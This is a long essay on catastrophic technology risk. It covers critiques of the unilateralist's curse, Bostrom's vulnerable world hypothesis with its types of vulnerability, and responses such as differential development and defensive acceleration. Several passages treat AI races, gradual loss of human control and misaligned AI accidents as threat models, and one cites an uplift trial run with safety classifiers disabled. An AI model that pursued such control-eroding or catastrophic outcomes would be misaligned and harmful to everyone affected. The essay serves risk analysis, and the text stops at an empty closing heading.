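In his 2016 response, Armstrong accepts the argument but questions how often it matters. In the model, the decision to go ahead is final, but in practice other people usually get a chance to stop a bad project. Suppose a program finds a promising malaria drug but flags possible side effects. The researcher should still pass the drug on, because later stages of development exist to catch such problems. Entrepreneurs also pursue ideas that most people think worthless, and society benefits from their trying even though most fail.

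This is right about drugs and start-ups, but Armstrong makes exceptions for rare but extreme risks, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. One of his examples is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous, which scientists defended with safety reviews designed for ordinary experiments. Another is leaded petrol, which no government of the 1920s was equipped to stop. He places future AI, though not the AI of 2016, in all three categories, so his response supports Bostrom and colleagues on this subject.

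Hornbein (2020) goes further in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* and disputes the premise that the world has too much unilateral action. Hornbein argues that people already hold back out of reflexive conformity, loyalty to friends, and fear of punishment or losing funding, and that a general principle of conformity would slow progress further. Where real caution is needed, as with weapons technology, Hornbein thinks the dangers are well known and altruists acting alone are a minor factor. Hornbein concludes that people who want to stop something should argue from its specific harms.

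Several of Hornbein's examples don't fit the model, in which people share a goal and differ only in their estimates of an action's value. Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, faced opponents with different goals. A commenter on the essay makes a similar point about Galileo and Ellsberg. Ignaz Semmelweis, who wanted doctors to wash their hands, is a better example, because his colleagues also wanted their patients to live. But his case differs from publishing a recipe for a weapon, which nobody can withdraw, because a hospital can try handwashing for a month and count the deaths.

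The essay is a persuasive warning against using the curse to discourage every unpopular idea, but it does not show that altruists rarely do harm when the stakes are high. In the experiments by Lewis and colleagues, participants who shared a goal usually imposed risky events too often, despite the ordinary pressures to conform.

Commenters also pointed out that a large majority may reflect little independent judgement. If 90 percent of a population takes its view from the same guru, that view counts as one estimate. Agreement between people who normally think differently is much stronger evidence, and a group can get it only if its members form their own opinions. One commenter advised "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which is close to Bostrom and colleagues' slogan.

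Davis (2020), in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, argues that the principle also applies to would-be censors. A review board will suppress too many articles if each member has a veto. The definition of the principle already covers this case, but people who cite the curse to silence somebody tend to forget this.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes the most technical criticism, disputing the assumption that people act on their own estimates without considering what others know. Suppose fifteen scientists each receive a private hint about whether publishing a paper would do good or harm, and each hint is correct 75 percent of the time. If they all follow their hints, one scientist's decision to publish matters only if the other fourteen stay silent, which means they all received unfavourable hints. Together, the one favourable and fourteen unfavourable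 hints favour harm by about 1.6 million to one, so a rational scientist would stay silent despite receiving a favourable hint.

But the others can reason in the same way. If they all stay silent whatever their hints, a scientist learns nothing from their silence and should publish after all if her own hint is favourable. In equilibrium, a scientist with a favourable hint therefore randomizes, publishing about 15 percent of the time.

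With these numbers, a group of fifteen naive scientists would publish a harmful paper 99 percent of the time, and a group of fifteen rational ones about 43 percent of the time. But the rational group would also suppress a good paper about 18 percent of the time. If good and harmful papers are equally common, its overall error rate is 30 percent, worse than the 25 percent of a single scientist following a hint. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2 percent of the time.

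So the criticism succeeds against anyone who thinks that the curse afflicts all altruists, however rational. It doesn't remove the need for the principle, since rational adjustment is one of Bostrom and colleagues' own ways of following it and, in this example, performs much worse than a vote. As evidence on whether people adjust in practice, the post cites Hendricks and colleagues (2003), who found that firms bid impressively rationally in federal auctions. But those firms stood to lose their own money if they overbid, whereas most of the harm from a dangerous release falls on other people. In Lewis and colleagues' experiments, which are closer to the case of AI and included AI researchers as participants, people adjusted too little.

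### When rivals have declined

By March 2026 Anthropic had discovered that its model Mythos could hack at the level of a nation state (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*). Suppose five developers had models with a similar ability, and four had decided not to release theirs to the public. The fifth believes that releasing its model would do more good than harm, because defenders could use it to find and fix their own weaknesses.

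Under the principle, the fifth developer should first find out why the others declined. If each of the four made an independent estimate and declined because it was negative, the fifth should release only if its own estimate is above about 3.3, under the assumptions used for the table. That is more than three times the size of a typical error. If the four were already using the cautious threshold of 1.13, their refusals are weaker evidence, since some of them may have thought the release mildly beneficial. The fifth can then also use 1.13. If all four relied on the same adviser's negative estimate, they count as one opinion and the threshold falls to about 0.8. If they declined because they feared lawsuits, their refusals provide very little evidence about how the release would affect the world.

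A developer that still favours release after this adjustment should seek a joint decision, preferably one that also involves people the release could hurt, and accept the result. It can still argue publicly that the others are wrong. It should be especially reluctant to act alone when it can't reverse the release.

The principle does not cover a laboratory that pauses while its rivals continue, because such a pause doesn't impose an outcome on everyone. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends pauses of this kind if the laboratory resumes training when others fail to follow. The principle also applies only to those acting for the common good, so it does not restrain a developer that wants to release mainly for the revenue.

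## The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) considers the danger that some future invention could be so destructive, or so tempting to misuse, that civilization would not survive it with anything like its present institutions. This danger is broader than that of mistakes by well-meaning people.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a large urn, with no way to put a ball back once it is drawn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or bring both benefits and harms. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls but no black one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

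Bostrom uses the atomic bomb to explain what he means by luck. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and a piece of glass. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why. If a government had closed the physics departments, some of the banned students would have worked out the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery themselves. If it had confiscated glass and batteries, people would have hidden some. Sooner or later people would have started destroying cities, for revenge, for ransom or out of curiosity. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live under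 constant police surveillance without glass or electricity. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb any more.

### The exact claim

Loosely, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, it is that if technology continues to develop, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

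- limited preventive policing: states cannot make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to commit illegal acts, even acts that over 99 percent of the population strongly oppose
- limited global governance: the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when vital national security interests are at stake
- diverse motives: many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves

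Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than 50 percent that lasts over a decade. In 2019, 15 percent was about 1.16 billion people. That is more than double the share of humanity killed by both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. In the Great Depression, world GDP fell by 15 percent or less and mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to identify harm bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to much stronger policing and global governance.

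Even if the hypothesis is true, civilization could survive, because people might change the default condition in time. A vulnerability can also disappear if someone invents an affordable defence. Bostrom considered it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, although he thought it unreasonable to be at all confident that it was false.

### Four types of vulnerability

In a Type-1 vulnerability, such as "easy nukes", mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual will very probably cause devastation. How easy it must be depends on how much damage each attack does. The table shows how many attacks it would take to kill 15 percent of the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019.

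| Deaths per attack | Attacks needed | Successful attackers as a share of humanity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 1,155 | 1 in 6.7 million |
| 10 million | 116 | 1 in 66 million |
| 100 million | 12 | 1 in 640 million |
| 1 billion | 2 | 1 in 3.9 billion |

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean at least 7,700 people. If each had a weapon that kills a million, about 15 percent of them would have to succeed to devastate civilization. If the weapon killed a billion, two successes would be enough, so the danger would remain even if the weapon were much harder to make. If five semi-skilled people could build a small nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably escape. If they could build a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, civilization would probably last only a few years, because groups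 such as Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda have already tried to obtain such weapons.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so. The example is a nuclear standoff in which striking first is safe. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had weapons, particularly on submarines, that could survive a surprise attack, so each could expect retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first might have destroyed the other and survived fairly well itself. Each side would then have had a reason to attack simply because it feared that the other was about to.

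In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors who can each do only a little damage have an incentive to do it, and the total is devastating. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that driving cars and running factories would raise temperatures by 15 or 20 °C instead of about 3. He guesses that saving less than 1 percent of annual income might be enough to get half the world's population to contribute to such a disaster.

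A Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden danger that leads people to devastate civilization by accident. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, worried that a nuclear explosion might start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that no such reaction would occur, and the first test in 1945 confirmed this. But in 1954 American scientists got a different calculation badly wrong. They expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield 6 megatons, or 8 at most, because they assumed that only one of its two lithium isotopes would react. The other isotope contributed even more energy, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. It was lucky that the scientists made their mistake in calculating the bomb's yield and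 not in calculating whether the atmosphere would ignite.

Bostrom reserves Type-0 for disasters in which the actors would have gone ahead even with perfect coordination, because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the risks. If the 1945 test had ignited the atmosphere, the disaster might have been Type-2a instead. Suppose the scientists had put the chance of ignition at 1 percent and had needed another ten years to settle the question. They would presumably have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. The disaster would then have been Type-2a, because they took a risk they would have avoided if they had had no rival. Bostrom's clearer example of Type-0 is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into an exotic substance called strange matter.

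### Testing the premises

The argument for a Type-1 vulnerability has four premises: such a technology is possible, people will eventually discover it, defences will not keep pace, and somebody will use it. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion only about a 41 percent chance. But one black ball of any type would be enough to make the hypothesis true, so doubts about a particular weapon do not refute it.

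It is hard to show, without inventing one, that an easy means of mass destruction is possible. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, argues instead that people are bad at recognizing such possibilities before they understand the science. To someone who doesn't know nuclear physics, it seems absurd that pushing two inert lumps of metal together could destroy a city. Admiral William Leahy, an explosives expert who had taught physics and chemistry, was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off.

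Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, and a hot enough spark with a little oxygen could start a fire that spread across the planet. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, so the chemistry may not work exactly this way. Still, the inhabitants would have no reason to suspect the danger until they knew enough chemistry to cause it.

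Nuclear weapons are also cheaper in some respects than one might expect. Nielsen estimates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost roughly $50,000 as electricity, and that one large American bomb cost about $8,000 per kiloton to develop and build. The scarcity of fissile material, rather than the cost of energy, therefore keeps such weapons out of private hands, and that scarcity is a fact of nature that could have been otherwise.

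Nielsen finds reasonable, up to a point, the optimistic argument that if catastrophe were easy, random events would already have wiped us out. But molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of random events have tried only a minute fraction of them, whereas a scientist who understands the subject can search for the dangerous ones directly.

People have survived every invention so far, but they could still eventually draw a black ball. Suppose there have been 1,000 major inventions, all safe, and each was an independent draw. If every possible proportion of black balls seemed equally likely before the first draw, the chance that the next 1,000 will also all be safe is about 50 percent. That figure depends heavily on the starting assumption, and someone who began by thinking that black balls were extremely rare would estimate a much lower risk.

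The economist Robin Hanson raised a better objection in a 2018 blog post on a draft of the paper, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or computers. He quoted Anders Sandberg, who had compared the lethality of weapons through history. Sandberg found that lethality rose enormously up to the hydrogen bomb, but that a nuclear weapon was about as lethal per dollar as an AK-47 rifle, and that the heavier weapons needed large support teams. This is evidence against a gradual move towards a Type-1 vulnerability. It is much weaker evidence against a sudden discovery, because no such series drawn up in 1938 could have shown whether fission bombs would be easy or hard to make.

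Drawing from the urn need not be completely blind, either. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes a "tech tree" that would show in advance where the dangerous technologies lie. If anyone could produce such a map, people might be able to avoid those technologies, but it would also show malicious people where to look.

The premise that defences will not keep pace is probably the easiest to dispute. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that dangerous technologies have antidotes. For example, cheap vaccines, better masks or improvements to the immune system could counter an engineered virus. The essay also argues that faster progress can be safer. If a dangerous technology would arrive in 10 years and its antidote in 14, doubling the pace of research would bring them forward to years 5 and 7, so the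 world would be exposed for two years instead of four.

One commenter on the essay replied that discovering an antidote is different from deploying it. If manufacture and distribution take three years however fast research goes, the period of exposure falls only from seven years to five. A vaccine has to reach people everywhere, but an attacker may need to succeed just once. The commenter conceded that far more people want to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one.

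The balance between attack and defence differs from field to field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. In computer security, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes how Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a database engine, and fixed it before release. But the paper stresses that companies benefit from better defences only if they invest in them.

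Nielsen points out that how dangerous a technology is depends on the conditions around it. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-retardant materials, firefighters and suitable laws. The same invention could therefore be a black ball in one century and a grey one in the next, which is a weakness of the urn metaphor, since it gives each ball a fixed colour.

The last premise, that somebody will use the technology, looks fairly safe, and it does not depend much on how many people are willing. Depending on the weapon, devastation might require anywhere from one attacker to several thousand. Bostrom treats each tenfold step in this range as about equally likely, and suggests that halving the number of willing people (the "apocalyptic residual") might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. (Halving a number moves it by 0.3 of a tenfold step, which is 10 percent of a three-step range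 and 5 percent of a six-step range.) But people who want to commit mass murder may be unusually bad at long technical projects, which matters more for a pathogen that takes a year to make than for a bomb that takes an afternoon.

Nielsen's "friendly world hypothesis" is roughly the opposite of Bostrom's view. It holds that people are extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as they are. He believed something like this for most of his life, and thinks many technology enthusiasts take it for granted. Neither hypothesis is testable in the usual sense. A cheap invention that killed everyone would refute the friendly version too late to be useful, and still would not show that the outcome had been nearly inevitable. People instead rely on intuitions from their own professions, and a security expert's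 intuitions are very different from an economist's.

### Collapse without a black ball

Manheim (2020), in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, argues that white and grey balls could bring down civilization by themselves. As technologies accumulate, they come to depend on one another, until some shock causes a general collapse. A family farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals. A modern farm needs satellites, microchips and remote servers. If a system requires all N of its components, and component *i* fails with probability F<sub>i</sub>, independently of the others, then the chance that the system fails is

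1 − (1 − F<sub>1</sub>)(1 − F<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − F<sub>N</sub>)

If ten components each have an independent 1 percent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is nearly 10 percent. With a hundred components, it is 63 percent.

Backups greatly reduce this risk. If each of the hundred components has an independent substitute that is just as reliable, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000, and the risk to the system drops from 63 percent to 1 percent. But substitutes are often less independent than they seem. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, car makers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory, which had shut down. Manheim also argues that firms spend too little on resilience, because a firm's own losses are limited to going out of business, while the damage to everyone else may be far greater. Moderate spending can even make matters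 worse, since people build larger and more complex systems on top of ones that rarely fail.

The argument also assumes that efficiency will keep taking priority over resilience in at least one critical system, such as agriculture, that weaknesses will remain hard to find, that people will be unable to return to simpler methods, and that failures will spread or have a common cause. Manheim offers evidence for each assumption, but mostly from disruptions on the scale of a paint shortage, which are far smaller than the death of 15 percent of humanity. The logical point is more convincing. Even a proof that the urn contained no black balls would not show that the world was safe, and stronger policing would not prevent a collapse that nobody intended.

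### Which type advanced AI would be

Bostrom discusses the dangers of AI mostly in the paper's notes. In one, he gives a race to develop superintelligence as a real-world case of Type-2a. The leading developer may have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to a rival who will take greater risks. The Manhattan Project would have faced a similar choice if there had been a 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere.

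AI could also create a Type-2a vulnerability by weakening nuclear deterrence, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe warned. Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that might give states a reason to strike first, and notes that it, drones and better sensors already threaten the deterrents of states with small arsenals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a more extreme view, on which the leader in an AI race could eventually neutralize its rivals quickly, with little or no loss to itself. A rival that expected this would have a reason to attack while it still could.

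In another note, Bostrom considers rulers who might kill much of their own population once AI police could suppress any revolt and robots could do the work. He thinks the incentive would be weak in many such scenarios, because the ruler would be secure without killing anyone and automation would make it cheap to give everybody a high standard of living.

Gradual harm would be Type-2b. Each company or government might gain a little by handing one more decision to a machine, until people no longer controlled anything important. This resembles the gradual loss of values on Dafoe's list of catastrophes. Such an outcome could be an existential catastrophe, but it might not count as devastation under Bostrom's definition, because nobody would have to die and GDP might rise the whole time.

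An AI accident is Type-0 only if the developers would have released the system even without competition, because they wrongly believed it was worth the risk. That could happen if a dangerous system behaved well in every test. But the risk from misaligned AI is hardly hidden, since people have been warning about it for decades. Nielsen even thinks that early warnings inspired several power-oriented people to start what became the leading AI companies. An accident is Type-2a if developers know about the danger and go ahead because their rivals will, and this seems more likely.

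Some routes to an AI catastrophe do not fit any single type in Bostrom's typology. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) mentions malicious use, competitive deployment, organizational failure and interactions among deployed systems. Malicious use by individuals is Type-1, and competitive deployment is Type-2a. Interactions among deployed systems are closer to Manheim's fragile world than to any of Bostrom's types.

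*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on Type-1. It tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks working on five tasks that modelled the process. All of them had the internet, and a randomly chosen half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

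Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (69 percent against 55 percent) and generally got further through the procedures. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

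This is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but so few people finished that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

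Even a modest improvement could matter if one success were enough for a catastrophe. If a thousand people each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a devastating pathogen, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one succeeds. Multiplying each person's chance by 1.4 raises this to 75 percent, and multiplying it by 2.6 raises it to 93 percent.

The trial was easier than a real weapons project in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and worked on separate, partly simplified steps. But the models were far less capable than those of late 2026. Most were from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

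Anthropic, at least, has reached more worrying conclusions about newer models. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated the model as having reached the lower of two risk thresholds, for non-novel chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons of these types. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

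## Responses to a vulnerable world: slower technology, surveillance and global governance

To survive a black ball, civilization would need what Bostrom calls stabilization, which means moving far enough from the semi-anarchic default condition that a vulnerability does not end in catastrophe. He considers four ways to achieve this: restricting technology, changing people's motives, making preventive policing much more effective, and establishing effective global governance. He concludes that restricting technology and changing motives offer only limited protection, so a general solution has to come from policing and governance.

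The table summarizes what each route can do about destruction by individuals (Type-1), destruction by powerful actors with an incentive to cause it (Type-2a), small harms that add up (Type-2b) and unforeseen accidents (Type-0). Bostrom says little about Type-0 in this context, so most of the last column follows from his definition of it.

| Route | Type-1 | Type-2a | Type-2b | Type-0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
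| Restricting technology | Buys time | Buys time | Buys time | Helps only if somebody suspects the danger |
| Changing motives | Hardly helps | Helps if a few powerful states change | Helps in a narrow range of cases | Does not help, since nobody intends harm |
| Preventive policing | Main remedy | Could help or make matters worse | Usually unnecessary | Does not help directly |
| Global governance | Needed if any state refuses to police | Main remedy | Main remedy | Hardly helps, since the actors would agree to go ahead |

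### Restricting technology

Stopping technological development altogether would require almost everyone in the world to stop inventing things. Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic and would be a disaster if it succeeded. Permanent stagnation would prevent humanity from achieving most of its potential, so it would itself be an existential catastrophe.

Giving up particular lines of research is more promising. Bostrom's example is the use of lasers to enrich uranium. This might make nuclear power slightly cheaper, but it would also let people produce bomb material with less energy and in a smaller plant. Discouraging the research would sacrifice little and preserve one of the main obstacles to building a bomb.

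Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, reviews past restrictions on technology. They tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one body can make and enforce the decision. Controls on materials and equipment have limited the spread of nuclear weapons, for example, and bans on human cloning have held mainly because hardly anyone wants to clone people. A United Nations protocol banned lasers designed to blind soldiers in 1995, before any army had used them in battle.

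Restrictions tend to fail when people can develop a technology cheaply and out of sight, or when demand is strong. Decades of drug laws have not stopped people from making drugs. American export controls on encryption largely failed in the 1990s because code is easy to move across borders. Sandberg found no ban that was completely effective. Restrictions are particularly likely to fail against Type-1 vulnerabilities, because a technology that anyone can use to destroy a city is likely to be cheap and easy to hide.

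Training a leading AI model takes an enormous data centre, which inspectors could find. But a finished model is a file that people can copy, many companies and governments want one, and no single authority governs them all.

### Changing the order of inventions

Differential technological development means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Bostrom stated the principle in 2002 with existential risks in mind, and his 2019 paper extends it to technologies that could devastate civilization without ending it.

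Even if somebody will eventually invent everything, changing the timing can matter because it can affect the order in which technologies arrive. Sandberg discusses a version of this premise, Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology can provide. Sandberg sees no strong reason why people could not have invented vaccines before they started making long sea voyages. If they had, the Americas might have escaped the epidemics that followed European contact.

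Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 10 years and its antidote in 14, with each year in between carrying a 5 percent chance of devastation. The total risk is then 18.5 percent (1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup>). Delaying the dangerous technology by a year and bringing the antidote forward by a year would halve the gap and reduce the risk to just under 10 percent, although people would still end up with both technologies.

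Scientists sometimes justify dangerous work by saying that somebody else would do it if they did not. Bostrom replies that such work is a waste of time and money unless it makes a discovery happen sooner, in which case it also brings the danger closer. In the example, one more month of exposure would add about a third of a percentage point to the risk. With at least 1.16 billion deaths at stake, that is about 4 million expected deaths.

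The principle makes sense only if people can tell something about a technology before they invent it. Bostrom therefore revises his urn metaphor, in which the colour of each ball is a complete surprise. He suggests that the balls have different textures that hint at their colours, and that elastic bands connect some of them, so that pulling out one drags others along. He also admits that better timing cannot deal with a lasting vulnerability, for instance one that lasts because a defence is much harder to invent than the weapon.

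Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, adapt the principle for research funders and regulators. They propose looking at how the technologies in a whole portfolio affect one another, and then changing their relative timing to reduce a specific risk. Three kinds of technology can reduce the risk from another one, and Sandberg, who was one of Sandbrink's co-authors, gives examples of each:

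- safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself, like the coded locks that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s
- defensive technologies leave it as it is but reduce the harm, like seat belts in cars
- substitute technologies provide the same benefits with less risk, like solar power in place of coal

Sandberg notes that safety features often achieve little if engineers add them late. The armed forces resented the coded locks, for example, and may have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros.

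Solar power is a more encouraging case. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings cut it by about 89 percent. Early support therefore helped make a safer substitute competitive.

Sandbrink and colleagues point out that their approach requires people to foresee a technology's effects and influence when it arrives. They conclude that both are sometimes possible. Their revised version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), makes much the same argument under a new name.

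It is usually easier to speed up protective technologies than to slow down dangerous ones, because researchers welcome new funding and resist cuts. Sandberg also points out that slowing a technology down requires everyone to hold back, whereas a good protective project needs only one willing funder. This makes the unilateralist's curse an advantage, but only if the project really is protective.

### Defensive acceleration

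Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a more optimistic version of the principle in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls it d/acc, short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He proposes building technologies that favour defence over attack without giving more power to a central authority.

A sequel, *d/acc* (2025), describes a hypothetical outbreak of a new virus in 2042. Pocket air testers can detect the virus within a day or so of scientists sequencing it, and medical centres around the world can make a vaccine from open-source instructions within weeks. Good ventilation has already slowed its spread. About 60 percent of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. That is enough to end the outbreak within two months without lockdowns or universal surveillance.

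Critics from the AI safety community argued that if AI could surpass people within a few years, society may not have time to build such defences, so somebody also has to slow down the dangerous work. Buterin found this the most compelling argument against his original essay and conceded that he had offered no specific way to slow it down. He now favours making users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for the harm it does. If that is not enough, he would support the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips, for instance, might run only if three international bodies all renewed their permission every week. This departs considerably from decentralization, although he would spread the authority over several bodies and leave consumer devices alone.

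*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about defensive acceleration because defences would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. If there were five such weapons, and each defence had an independent 90 percent chance of being good enough, the chance of all five being good enough would be only 59 percent. This is a reason not to rely on defensive technology alone, but even one successful defence would remove a route to catastrophe.

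Nielsen notes that neither Bostrom's proposal nor Buterin's explains how to make protective work profitable. Clean indoor air, for example, protects everyone in a building, including those who paid nothing for it, so a market will provide too little of it. The classic remedy is to tax harmful technologies, and Nielsen suggests that an "AI danger tax" might work somewhat like a carbon tax. Such a tax would be hard to set because AI models can also benefit people who never pay for them and the worst harms lie in the future.

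*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) offers an argument against slowing science down in general. In its model, large organizations have the latest capabilities and small groups get them T years later. If science advances at a rate g per year, the ratio of safe capabilities to offensive ones is

(s/o) × (1 + g)<sup>T</sup>

where s and o measure how much safe and offensive capability science produces. The ratio rises with g because faster progress leaves small groups further behind. With a lag of 20 years, raising the growth rate from 1 to 3 percent a year improves the ratio by 48 percent.

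AI may weaken this effect by giving small groups a fraction x of the capabilities that only large organizations would otherwise have. The ratio then becomes

s / (o × [x + (1 − x)/(1 + g)<sup>T</sup>])

If x is 0.5, the same increase in growth improves the ratio by only 17 percent, and if x is 1, it makes no difference.

The model includes only the offensive capabilities of small groups, so it does not apply to a Type-2a vulnerability, in which large states are the danger. Faster science also increases the absolute amount of offensive capability, which matters more than the ratio if a single successful attack would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

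### Sorting protective AI research from dangerous AI research

Differential development of AI means speeding up safety research and slowing down research that makes systems more capable, but much research advances both safety and capabilities. For example, training language models on people's ratings of their answers grew partly out of safety research, because it makes models better at doing what people want. It also made them much easier to sell as chatbots, which attracted money for building more powerful models.

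Experts have misjudged much simpler technologies. In the 1960s Soviet censors allowed Pyotr Ufimtsev to publish his work on surfaces that did not reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated it and used it to develop a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks it is easier to anticipate a technology's effects when the danger follows from its defining features, when it improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. It is hardest for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mostly indirect. AI often improves in fairly predictable steps, but it is about as general-purpose as a technology can be.

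It helps to compare a project's effects on safety and on capability. Suppose dangerous AI is 8 years away and reliable safety methods are 10 years away, a gap of 24 months. A project that brings safety forward by six months and dangerous AI forward by three reduces the gap to 21 months. If it brought dangerous AI forward by nine months instead, the gap would grow to 27 months, even if everyone working on it called it safety research. Since nobody can measure these effects precisely, a company can easily describe profitable work as protective. That description is more believable when the work does little to improve a product, as with research on detecting deception by a model.

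*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers how long to delay AI. It distinguishes step risks, which people face once when they make a transition, from state risks, which build up for as long as they remain in a dangerous situation. It argues that AI is probably the largest step risk, so delaying it by a year might reduce the total risk even if nobody can delay other dangerous technologies. If a year of safety research reduces the risk from AI by one percentage point while other new technologies add 0.2 points, waiting is worthwhile until the yearly benefit of the research falls below 0.2 points. The article therefore advises against delaying superintelligent AI for hundreds or thousands of years. Sandberg describes a related argument for moving cautiously but quickly, which is that safe superintelligence might protect people from other technologies. He notes that AI safety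 researchers still disagree about this argument.

### Changing motives

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent, so there is little hope of lowering the risk much by reducing their number. Halving is a change of 0.3 orders of magnitude, while the number of attackers a weapon would require could lie anywhere in a range of three to six orders of magnitude. In his illustration, each attacker could kill anywhere from a million people to everyone alive, a range of nearly four orders of magnitude, which gives a reduction of about 8 percent.

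By the same reasoning, halving the risk would require cutting the number of would-be destroyers to about a thirtieth of what it was if the range is three tenfold steps, and to a thousandth if it is six. No education or mental health programme could plausibly achieve that worldwide.

The estimate holds only if the number of willing people starts at the top of the range. If it starts halfway up a six-step range, some weapons already require more attackers than exist, and halving the number reduces the remaining risk by 10 percent instead of 5. Motives also matter more while only specialists can use a new technology. Closer screening of laboratory staff, for instance, could keep the technology away from dangerous people for a few years.

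Type-2a vulnerabilities are more responsive to changes in people's attitudes because they involve few actors. Bostrom notes that a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the nuclear powers regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do. In a Type-2b case, however, almost everyone is tempted. Suppose half the population would do something harmful to save 1 percent of their income, and a great moral improvement raised the saving needed to tempt them to 2 percent. The improvement would prevent disaster only if the harmful act saved people between 1 and 2 percent.

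### Preventive policing

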